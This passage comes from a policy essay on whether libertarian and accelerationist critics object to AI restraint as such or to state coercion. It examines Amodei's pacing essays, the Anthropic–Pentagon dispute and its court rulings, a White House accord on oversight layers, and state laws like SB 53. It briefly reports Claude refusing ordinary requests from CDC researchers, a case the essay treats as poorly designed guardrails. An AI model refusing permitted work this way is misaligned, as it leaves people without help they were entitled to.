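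That refusal came from Anthropic's own limits on what its models will do, not from a law or pact. It is a small but real example of the danger bayeslord described in 2023, in which a company's caution leaves a defender worse off. But it is better evidence against badly designed guardrails than against slowing down, because Anthropic could vet companies like Hugging Face in advance and let them ask such questions without training its next model any sooner.

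### An accelerationist case for pacing

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) supports a slowdown on the grounds that it would ultimately speed up AI development. His subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a saying popular among soldiers, who find that careful movements are often quicker than hurried ones.

This could be true of AI. Suppose one developer works at full speed but loses three months of the year to an accident and its aftermath, while another works at 80% of full speed and has no accident. The first makes nine months of full-speed progress and the second makes 9.6. OpenAI's pauses after the attack on Hugging Face suggest that accidents do delay developers. An accident bad enough to make governments ban further training would cause a much longer delay.

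An accelerationist who accepts this reasoning would answer no to the first question, at least for some delays, while still believing that progress should go as fast as possible. But that support depends on how much the careful developer slows down. At 70% of full speed, it would make only 8.4 months' worth of progress, and the accelerationist should then prefer the developer that had the accident. Altman's support doesn't depend on making up the lost time, because he said that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and that pacing would be worth it.

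### How many objected to slowing down as such

Twelve of these critics can be grouped by their main complaint. The grouping excludes Huang, because he spoke before the essay appeared, and Karpf, because he wants public authorities to do more. It also excludes the Free Beacon.

| Main complaint | Critics | Does it apply to a company that slows down alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The government would set the rules | Sacks, Webster | No |
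| Rivals would agree on limits | Gomez, The American Conservative | No |
| The motive is selfish | Burry, Mikhailov, the Global Times | Only as a doubt about sincerity |
| The danger is exaggerated | Selland | Yes, but he thinks a company that believes in slowing down must do it |
| A rival would get ahead | Trump, Jiang | Yes, for as long as the rival keeps going |
| Delay has costs of its own | El Espectador, Blaze Media | Yes, though both aim mainly at regulation |

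Seven of the twelve critics objected mainly to compulsion, coordination or motive. The other five gave reasons that would also count against a voluntary delay. However, Trump's and Jiang's reasons apply only while a rival keeps going, and Selland thinks a company that believes in slowing down should do it. In the quoted remarks, none of the twelve claims that a company does wrong by slowing down even if nobody overtakes it and no law is involved.

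The sorting is rough because several critics had more than one complaint, and The American Conservative could go in three rows. The sample is also small and lopsided, since it contains only people who post on social media, write columns or talk to reporters, many of whom have money at stake. It doesn't include Andreessen, Verdon, Thierer or anyone from a libertarian think tank, so the people most likely to hold either objection in its pure form are missing. Because Amodei had asked for regulation, his critics talked about regulation. Their silence about voluntary delay doesn't mean they approve of it, particularly since few people would have wanted to defend haste a few weeks after the details of the Hugging Face attack came out.

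### The second essay

Amodei published a second part on 30 November, giving more detail about the laws he wanted. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists his proposals: mandatory risk assessments, independent tests backed by government power to block a model, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. He still opposed a full pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

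Many libertarians prefer liability to regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI laws should not protect them from lawsuits. But Amodei does not think liability is enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. A critic like Hanson, who has suggested liability rules as an alternative to regulation, would probably accept Amodei's position on liability but dispute that more is needed.

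The waiting period allows a closer comparison of voluntary and mandatory restraint than anything in the September essay, because Anthropic had already imposed a shorter one on itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company now waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Someone who objects only to coercion can accept Anthropic's rule and reject the law, while someone who objects to restraint should dislike both, but the law more, because its wait is longer and applies to every frontier company.

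Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, attacked the law. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that the essay discusses at length how to make AI behave well but never addresses how to make the regulators who could shut it down do the same. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the regulators and auditors would come from a network of Amodei's friends, relatives and funders. Neither complaint is a reason for Anthropic to drop its 14 days or to start training its next model before January, the date to which it had voluntarily postponed the work.

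## When the state tries to remove a company's limits

The second question is whether the state may force a company to drop its restraint. A dispute from earlier in 2026 is better evidence on this than the replies to Amodei's essay, because nobody who replied wanted the government to make Anthropic go faster. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic because the company would not let the military use its model Claude for two purposes.

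### How the dispute unfolded

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

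In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. The limits were only written terms, since Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

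On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Under that law he could have compelled Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

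On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation over the Defense Production Act, and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

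Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin, in California, held a hearing on 24 March and soon issued a preliminary injunction. She held another hearing on 30 July, which Parloff (2026) recorded as it happened in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no fair chance to respond, and had misapplied a statute about sabotage by adversaries.

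A month later the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second statute covers risks from "any person", so the government did not need to show that Anthropic was hostile. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

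As of late 2026, Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the first designation and the wider ban, but the second designation keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was already close in September to moving its classified work to other companies' models.

### What libertarians objected to

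In *The Federal Government's Crusade Against Anthropic Raises First Amendment Concerns*, J.D. Tuccille (2026), a contributing editor at Reason, argues that sellers may put conditions on what they sell and that buyers may go elsewhere. He had no complaint about the Pentagon cancelling its contract. "Nobody, the Defense Department included, should be forced to do business with Anthropic," he writes, but he argues that the government may not punish people for refusing to do what they think is wrong. He considers the company's two limits reasonable but says this doesn't matter, because it may set whatever limits it likes. He cites as a precedent Barrett Firearms, which for years has refused to sell to government agencies in places where civilians may not own large-bore guns.

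A second Reason writer made the same distinction before the deadline passed. In *Pentagon to Anthropic*, Brown calls losing the contract disappointing but not outrageous. Using the Defense Production Act, she argues, would amount to seizing the company's property. She quotes Dean Ball's remark that the two threats were incoherent, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military and the other that it was indispensable to it.

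Like Rothbard, both writers leave the Pentagon free to stop buying. The ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic is harder to classify. Rothbard defended private boycotts, and one could describe the ban as a boycott by a very large customer that also tells its other suppliers whom to avoid. But the government spends tax money and can prosecute people, as Trump had just warned Anthropic. Judge Lin also found that Congress had never authorised the Pentagon to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with a company.

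The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, joined a court brief in support of Anthropic. The other signatories included the civil liberties groups the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Thomas Berry, who directs Cato's constitutional studies centre, said in a Cato Institute statement that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing to change its algorithm and abandon its guidelines, which he called "retaliation against protected speech". Berry treats the way a company designs its model as expression.

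Berry's argument protects companies in fewer cases than Tuccille's main one, because it depends on why the government acted. Judge Lin thought officials were punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The D.C. Circuit thought they were reacting to its refusal of a contract term, so it rejected the free-speech claim. If the D.C. Circuit was right about the motive, Berry's case is much weaker, but the damage to Anthropic's business is the same. An objection based on property and contract doesn't depend on Hegseth's motive.

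Jennifer Huddleston, who works on technology policy at the Cato Institute, based part of her argument on consequences. In the institute's *Expert Available* (2026), she warned that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies what the government is willing to do to them, and that foreign governments might copy the tactic. After the March hearing, she said in the institute's *Cato Expert* (2026) that the case was far more than a procurement dispute, but noted that an injunction would not make the Pentagon resume using Claude.

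Huddleston (2026), in *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*, also wants Congress to stop agencies from bulk-buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. On weapons, she thinks it is reasonable to expect an accountable human to be involved in a decision to kill. Her proposals overlap with Anthropic's two limits, but they would bind the government instead of AI developers, so a libertarian can support them and still object to coercion.

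Some defenders of the company's right to refuse were not libertarians. The Argument's *Anthropic and the right to say no* warns liberals against defending Anthropic merely because they agree with it about surveillance and weapons. If companies deserve protection only when they are correct, officials will decide which ones qualify. Its other examples include a drug company that won't supply drugs for executions and a hotel that won't house immigration agents. This argument is very close to Waldron's right to do wrong.

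### The case for the Pentagon

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Wiblin, in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, treats his argument as the strongest version of the charge that Anthropic was being undemocratic. Luckey points out that even a clause against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. If a contract gives the supplier a say in such decisions, unelected executives such as Amodei help make military policy, and voters can't remove them as they could a president who used AI badly.

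The Pentagon also had practical worries. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. The D.C. Circuit accepted that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at another agency. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas had worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Training can make a model refuse requests even after Anthropic has handed it over, which a purely contractual limit doesn't do.

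Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. But he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

If Anthropic may decline the government's business, the Pentagon had no right to use the Defense Production Act to make it sell on the government's terms. The argument about democracy gives an elected government a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from somebody else, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to accept the government's terms. Wiblin replies to Luckey that voters choose the leaders who decide about defence, but that nobody has to supply those leaders with whatever they demand "on pain of destruction".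 The Daily Economy's *Anthropic vs. The Pentagon*, published by a free-market institute, grants that the Pentagon's argument "has force" because defence is one of the state's core duties. It answers that the state may buy weapons but may not override the sellers' conscience.

The record also weakens the practical worries. The researchers Claude refused to help worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem when it found out. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Wiblin adds that the contract did not let Anthropic cut the military off suddenly.

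The Pentagon also seems to tolerate similar limits from another company. OpenAI says that its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is OpenAI's description, and small differences in contract wording could matter a great deal. Still, it is hard to see why the same limits would threaten democracy only when Anthropic asks for them.

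Force would be easier to defend if the military had no other supplier. In February Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, which made Anthropic a little like Rothbard's town doctor, whom many people would have forced to work. But Hegseth undercut this defence when he told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argued that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei says when he compares it to nuclear weapons, no government will let a private company control it, so Anthropic was naive to resist. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that the America First Policy Institute has since used Anthropic's warnings about AI against it in court. Wiblin answers that Thompson's prediction may be right, but that a predictable action can still be wrong. He also doubts that the government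 feared private control of AI, because it punished one company over a contract and offered that company's rivals looser terms.

### What the enthusiasts for speed said

Andreessen responded by accusing Anthropic's supporters of hypocrisy. In a post that Wiblin quotes, he claimed that everyone who had favoured "government control of AI" now opposed it. Wiblin, who has for years called for more oversight of AI, replies that people care about how a government uses its control as well as whether it has any. He compares himself to someone who would let a fire chief close streets for safety but would not let the chief demand bribes from drivers.

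The post leaves open whether Hegseth was right, but Andreessen's manifesto suggests an answer. He writes there that a sale needs a willing seller, and Anthropic was not willing to sell on Hegseth's terms. Andreessen could also have reversed his own charge and asked why people who had always opposed government control of AI were not defending the company.

Sacks was still the White House's AI adviser when the administration blacklisted Anthropic, but we cannot infer from that what he thought of the decision. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought their models were dangerous. He could consistently believe that a company may build as slowly as it likes but may not set terms for the army. Luckey's argument is likewise about who controls a weapon, so it would not count against a company that was merely slow to finish one.

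In February, Trump attacked Anthropic for trying to dictate how the military fights, and in September he rejected a slowdown because he thought China would take the lead. Both complaints are about national strength and have little to do with patients waiting for a cure. In June, his administration also used export controls to hold back Anthropic's Fable model. A government that wanted AI to spread as fast as possible would have had little reason to do that, so a wish to control an important technology explains his record better than a preference for speed.

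Several people and groups that want faster progress took Anthropic's side in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a joint brief from the Foundation for American Innovation, the Institute for Progress, Roots of Progress, the venture capital firm Fifty Years, Dean Ball and others. They evidently did not think their enthusiasm for technology required them to support the government. But they are not effective accelerationists in Verdon's sense, and the case did not make them choose between a company's freedom and faster AI.

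### Limits on use and limits on speed

The dispute is an imperfect test for the accelerationists because Anthropic's two limits didn't slow anything down. The Pentagon already had Claude, and Anthropic went on training new models. Slower development delays a model for everyone, but a limit on use only restricts what customers may do with a finished model, so Andreessen's argument about preventable deaths applies only weakly to it. He listed friendly fire among the deaths that AI could prevent, so he might say that the limit on autonomous weapons would lead to soldiers' deaths, but that argument doesn't apply to the limit on surveillance.

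In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted the time to improve its safeguards. The government did not order Anthropic to begin on the original date. Such an order would have been a closer test, because Andreessen and Verdon would have had to choose between getting the model sooner and leaving the company free to set its own schedule.

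Politics also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and some people may have enjoyed its trouble because they dislike its politics. Some of its defenders supported it simply because they oppose autonomous weapons.

The dispute is better evidence about libertarians. Even a minimal state is supposed to provide national defence, so the government had about as good an excuse for using force against an AI company as it will ever have. Tuccille and Cato still objected, and Tuccille said his objection did not depend on what the limits were, so the answer to the second question is clearly yes.

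### When the state pays for speed

Governments usually promote AI by milder means than the Defense Production Act. They can subsidise chip factories and data centres, buy part of a company, or stop lower levels of government from regulating AI. Someone who objects to restraint can welcome all of these because they make AI arrive sooner, but someone who objects to coercion has to judge each one separately.

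A subsidy doesn't force its recipient to do anything, so a follower of Rothbard would object only to the taxes that pay for it. A libertarian who argues from results would object that officials are worse than investors at choosing what to build. An accelerationist can agree, since Jezos and bayeslord think progress needs variety, and a government that backs a favourite reduces variety. But the accelerationist would have to weigh that loss against the extra computing power the subsidy pays for.

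When the government becomes a shareholder, it gains a say in the company. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, paying with grants it had promised but not yet handed over. Scott Lincicome, a trade specialist at Cato, warned that political considerations would increasingly drive Intel's decisions. Intel agreed to the deal about two weeks after Trump publicly demanded that its chief executive resign. A libertarian may reasonably wonder how free that agreement was, but an accelerationist who only wants more chips has much less reason to.

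Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, divides libertarians. Thierer has called for a moratorium on new state AI laws. A federal law that only cancels state penalties removes threats of force and spares companies from having to redesign their products for California, a burden Neil Chilson complained about. It also lets companies keep their own limits. Anthropic, for example, could still withhold a model, as it did with Mythos.

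Other libertarians distrust the power that pre-emption gives the federal government. A company can sometimes avoid one state's rules by doing business elsewhere, but it cannot easily escape a federal rule. Many proposals would also replace the state laws with national requirements, so the company would still face penalties and might face stricter ones later. Trump's executive order of December 2025 also threatens to withhold broadband funds from states whose AI laws the administration dislikes. This pressures state governments rather than companies, and libertarians disagree about whether a state government has any freedom worth protecting.

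The wording of a pre-emption law also matters. Huddleston notes that several states have restricted police use of facial recognition. If Congress cancelled every state law about AI, it would cancel those restrictions along with the rules for developers, and the police would be freer to watch people. An accelerationist might not mind, but a libertarian who wanted pre-emption to protect people from the state would have to ask for an exception for those restrictions.

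## Where voluntary commitments shade into compulsion

Hegseth threatened Anthropic openly and gave it a deadline, so his demand was clearly not a request. Other cases are less clear. A company may adopt a safety policy that no law requires because an official has warned it privately. Or it may adopt one freely and later be sued for breaking it, or see a legislature copy it into law with a fine for violations. Consistent opponents of coercion can object in all of these cases without objecting to restraint. But they have to say where their objection starts, because it doesn't cover everything that happened before then.

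### Promises made under an official's threat

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the first federal process for reviewing frontier models before release. A developer may give the government access to an unreleased model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners". *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency design the benchmark used to decide which models are covered. The benchmark is classified, and the NSA's director makes the final decision on each model. Taking part is voluntary, and *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

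Trump had nearly signed an earlier version, with a 90-day window, in May, but called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks had telephoned him that morning, purportedly to pass on an industry worry that "voluntary" review could become licensing in practice. Because the leaked draft already disclaimed any licensing power, Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that the real objection was to the government having any settled role at all.

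Events in June gave more support to Sacks's reported worry. Within two weeks of signing an order that ruled out licences, the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable. The order's disclaimer did not protect Anthropic, because the power to control exports comes from elsewhere. In July, Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, called the result "a licensing system in disguise" in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (2026). He thinks companies that skip the "pseudo-voluntary" tests will probably face retaliation.

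Fable is an awkward example of that, since Anthropic says it had worked with officials to test the model and had received assurances that it was safe. If so, the government punished a company that had cooperated. GPT-5.6 is a better example. OpenAI delayed the model, reportedly because the White House asked it to, then released it to a restricted group for two weeks. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suspects that the companies concluded resisting would be worse for them than complying. But OpenAI may also have thought the request was sensible.

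The anti-coercion objection applies once an official makes a penalty depend on a company's answer. The government's power to hurt a company is not enough, because it has that power over every company, and every conversation with an official would then count as a threat. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, has since said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". A company that agrees to a test after hearing this may be agreeing out of fear.

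Even then, a libertarian should blame Michael, not the company's safety policy. If the government credibly withdrew the threat and the company kept the policy anyway, the libertarian would have nothing left to object to.

Milton Mueller's Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic group that studies how states govern digital technology, had a broader concern about the June order. It noted that supporters of market-led development were happy that the review was voluntary and that the window had shrunk from 90 days to 30, but it considered any prior review of information technology by a country's security agencies a serious matter. As a precedent, it cited encryption, which the US government classified as a weapon in the 1970s and then spent decades trying to keep out of civilian hands.

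This objection is a prediction about what voluntary review will lead to. A developer that can decline the review without penalty has not been coerced, even if the precedent is worrying. The group also opposes a worldwide pause in AI development, partly because enforcing one would require "systematic surveillance and control" of computing everywhere. That concern does not apply to a single company pausing its own development, which requires no surveillance.

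### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a document that some writers call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and others call the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) gives its full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* also treats the second name as a description of the first. NDTV Profit calls it a one-page document, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* gives its length as two pages, including one of signatures.

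The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are also supposed to stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
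3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too.
4. A committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method. But the accord says that one day "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

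It is hard to know how freely the companies signed. They had all seen what happened to Fable, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was reportedly investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Cato Institute's article says that Michael's remark could be read as "jawboning", in which officials use pressure instead of law to get what they want. But more than two weeks before the ceremony, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to admit outside evaluators, so nobody needed to threaten them to get the third layer. There is less evidence about the other four companies.

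### Londoño's two judgments

Londoño criticized one voluntary arrangement in August and welcomed another in October. The first was the testing framework that agencies had drawn up under the June order, which the White House had reportedly decided not to publish. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) wrote that this approach "contravenes the rule of law" and could become as prescriptive as licensing. The public would not learn which companies were covered, what the criteria were, or who the trusted partners were. A month later the framework was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

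On 13 October, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though he thought it left questions unanswered. He counted among the accord's merits that auditors need no licence and that the FTC can punish a company for breaking a public promise.

| | Testing framework under the June order | Accord of 29 September |
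|---|---|---|
| Can the public read it? | No | Yes |
| Who examines the models or controls? | Government agencies, led by the NSA | Company staff and an outside auditor |
| Does the government see a model before release? | Yes, for up to 30 days | Not under the accord |
| What happens to a company that refuses? | Nothing officially, but it may fear export controls | Nothing officially, but it may fear export controls |

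The bottom row is the same for both because the accord took away none of the government's powers. Londoño's judgment changed because the government's role changed. Under the June order, officials examined models by standards that no outsider could check, and a company they disliked had no rule to appeal to. The accord leaves the checking to the companies and their auditors, and anyone can read what the companies agreed to do.

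Much of the August article is about secrecy rather than coercion. Londoño argues that testing is meant to reassure people and that secret tests can't do that. De Mooy, who thinks government review before release is reasonable in principle, makes a very similar complaint about unpublished thresholds. Someone who wanted far more regulation could agree with both of them.

Londoño does not always prefer voluntary measures to legal requirements. In July he called an approval process like the one for medicines "deeply flawed", but he granted that it would at least come with published reasons, a chance to appeal and oversight by Congress. He asked Congress to replace the White House's improvised scheme with a statute limited to significant risks. By November he was arguing for light-touch legislation in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026).

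A follower of Hayek could accept such a statute, but a follower of Rothbard would find it odd to respond to a threat by passing a law with penalties, and would want the threat withdrawn instead.

### When a broken promise becomes an offence

Londoño's point about the FTC raises the difficulty that a company that was free to publish no scaling policy can get into legal trouble over the one it published. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which generally means claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. Securities law similarly penalises important false statements to investors, and this will matter more to Anthropic if it sells shares to the public.

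Libertarians usually accept laws against fraud. Rothbard regarded fraud as a kind of theft, because a seller who lies about his goods takes the buyer's money without real consent. Suppose a hospital pays for a model because the developer says it has passed a set of security tests, but the developer never ran them. The developer has taken the hospital's money by deceit, so a court that makes the developer pay compensation is not initiating force.

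In *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard argues that the law should enforce transfers of property but not bare promises, so he does not treat every broken promise as fraud. If a film star promises to appear at a theatre and stays at home, he has behaved badly, but Rothbard would make him pay only if he had taken money for the appearance or put up a bond. A scaling policy is mostly a bare promise, since the public doesn't pay Anthropic to pause at a threshold. If Anthropic reached the threshold and announced that it would continue, Rothbard would not let the state fine the company, though people could still criticize it for breaking its word.

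On this strict view, the state should not punish a company unless someone handed over money or property because of a falsehood. Londoño evidently accepts more enforcement than that, since he is glad that the FTC can enforce public promises. He could still object if the agency enforced a promise that a company had openly withdrawn.

That last case matters most for scaling policies, because companies revise them so often. A statement about tests already run is true or false when the company makes it, but a statement about next year's plans is a lie only if the company doesn't intend to follow them, and it may later change its mind in good faith. If a regulator treated every revision as a deception, the first version of a scaling policy would become permanent, and the state would be enforcing a limit the company had adopted voluntarily. The company's lawyers would probably also advise it to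 promise less in future.

The Cato Institute's article gives some reason to worry about how officials might use this power. It reports that the FTC intends to act against AI companies if it considers ideological bias in their models to be a deceptive practice. An official who decides what counts as bias can use a law against deception to influence a model's output. The article also objects that no agency is clearly responsible for judging whether companies keep their new commitments, and that no threshold defines when a company has broken them.

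A libertarian who thinks OpenAI owes Hugging Face compensation can more easily accept the investigation of OpenAI, though he might ask why any fine went to the government.

### When a legislature copies the policy

Voluntary standards have become law before. Liu traces the history of a cybersecurity framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2014, which companies were free to ignore. In 2017 a presidential order required federal agencies to follow it, and agencies that did badly risked their technology budgets. Government contracts then spread the framework to private companies. States including Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah gave organizations that followed such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. The framework is still voluntary for private companies that run critical infrastructure.

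An opponent of coercion has little reason to object to most of this. A president who gives orders to his own agencies doesn't force any private person to do anything, and a company that dislikes the terms of a government contract can turn it down. The defence against lawsuits is more troublesome, mainly because it can harm victims. If a careless company owes its customers compensation for losing their data, a law that lets it escape the claim takes that compensation from them.

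Voluntary commitments do not always become law. In 2012 the Obama administration issued a voluntary Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and said it wanted to turn the principles into law. According to Liu, industry said the 2015 draft bill would block innovation, consumer groups said it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress would sponsor it.

State laws on frontier AI put penalties directly behind the documents that developers had been writing voluntarily.

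| Law | What it asks of a developer's own framework | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Write a safety protocol before training, follow it, publish a redacted copy and hire an outside auditor every year | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework that covers risk thresholds, safeguards and security, follow it, and give reasons for material changes | In force since 1 January 2026 |
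| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar framework | Signed in December 2025, with effect from 1 January 2027 |

SB 1047 would have gone well beyond enforcing companies' own commitments. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their own protocols allowed it. Critical harm included mass casualties and cyberattacks that caused at least $500 million in damage. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on how much they cost to train, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings.

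SB 53 leaves more to the developer. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and take in more than $500 million a year. They choose their own thresholds and can change them later if they publish the change and their reasons. But California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for not following its own framework or making materially false statements about following it. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its scaling policy risked embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit for deception. Now it also risks a fine, even if nobody bought anything because of the policy.

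Libertarians would have opposed both Californian measures, though SB 1047 would have left developers much less to decide. They can sort later bills, including Illinois' SB 315, in the same way, by asking whether a company breaks the law only when it departs from its own framework or also when it falls short of a state standard.

The anti-coercion objection to a statute begins when the legislature enacts the penalty, not when a company writes its policy or a legislator reads that policy and likes it. The objection applies even before the law takes effect. A developer that prepared a framework in 2026 because New York could punish it in 2027 was already responding to a threat. SB 1047 never reached this point because the governor vetoed it, though some companies may have promised more than they otherwise would have to try to avoid a similar bill.

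A company that already published and followed a framework may not notice any difference when SB 53 takes effect. According to Kiener, most theorists hold that a threat coerces someone only when it changes what he does. On that view, the law does not yet coerce such a company, but it would if the company wanted to abandon its framework and decided that it couldn't afford the fine.

Publishing a voluntary policy doesn't penalise anyone. Some critics may want to condemn it as a template for coercion, but the legislators who copied it made their own decision. Lobbying is different, because when Amodei asks for regulation that would bind his competitors, he is asking the state to use force. A libertarian can condemn that request without objecting to Anthropic's own policy.

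### The same thirty days

None of this matters to someone who objects to restraint. Suppose a developer gives the government the full 30 days of access and releases nothing in the meantime. It may have agreed because it hopes the NSA will find flaws its own staff missed, because Michael has threatened it, because it told customers it would and fears the FTC, or because its framework promises the review and California would fine it for skipping the review. A libertarian would approve of the first decision, condemn the second, and find the other two harder to judge. All four are equally bad under Andreessen's argument about preventable deaths, because people go without the model for 30 days in each case.

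Whether a framework is secret doesn't affect that argument either. Publishing it would tell patients how long they had to wait for a model, but wouldn't shorten the wait.

The accord shows the reverse. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of its four layers requires a company to delay a model. If Congress wrote them into law and added heavy fines, a libertarian would have a new objection. Someone who cared only about speed would object only if the audits delayed releases, and would object just as much if voluntary audits did so.

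## How the two objections get merged in arguments over scaling policies

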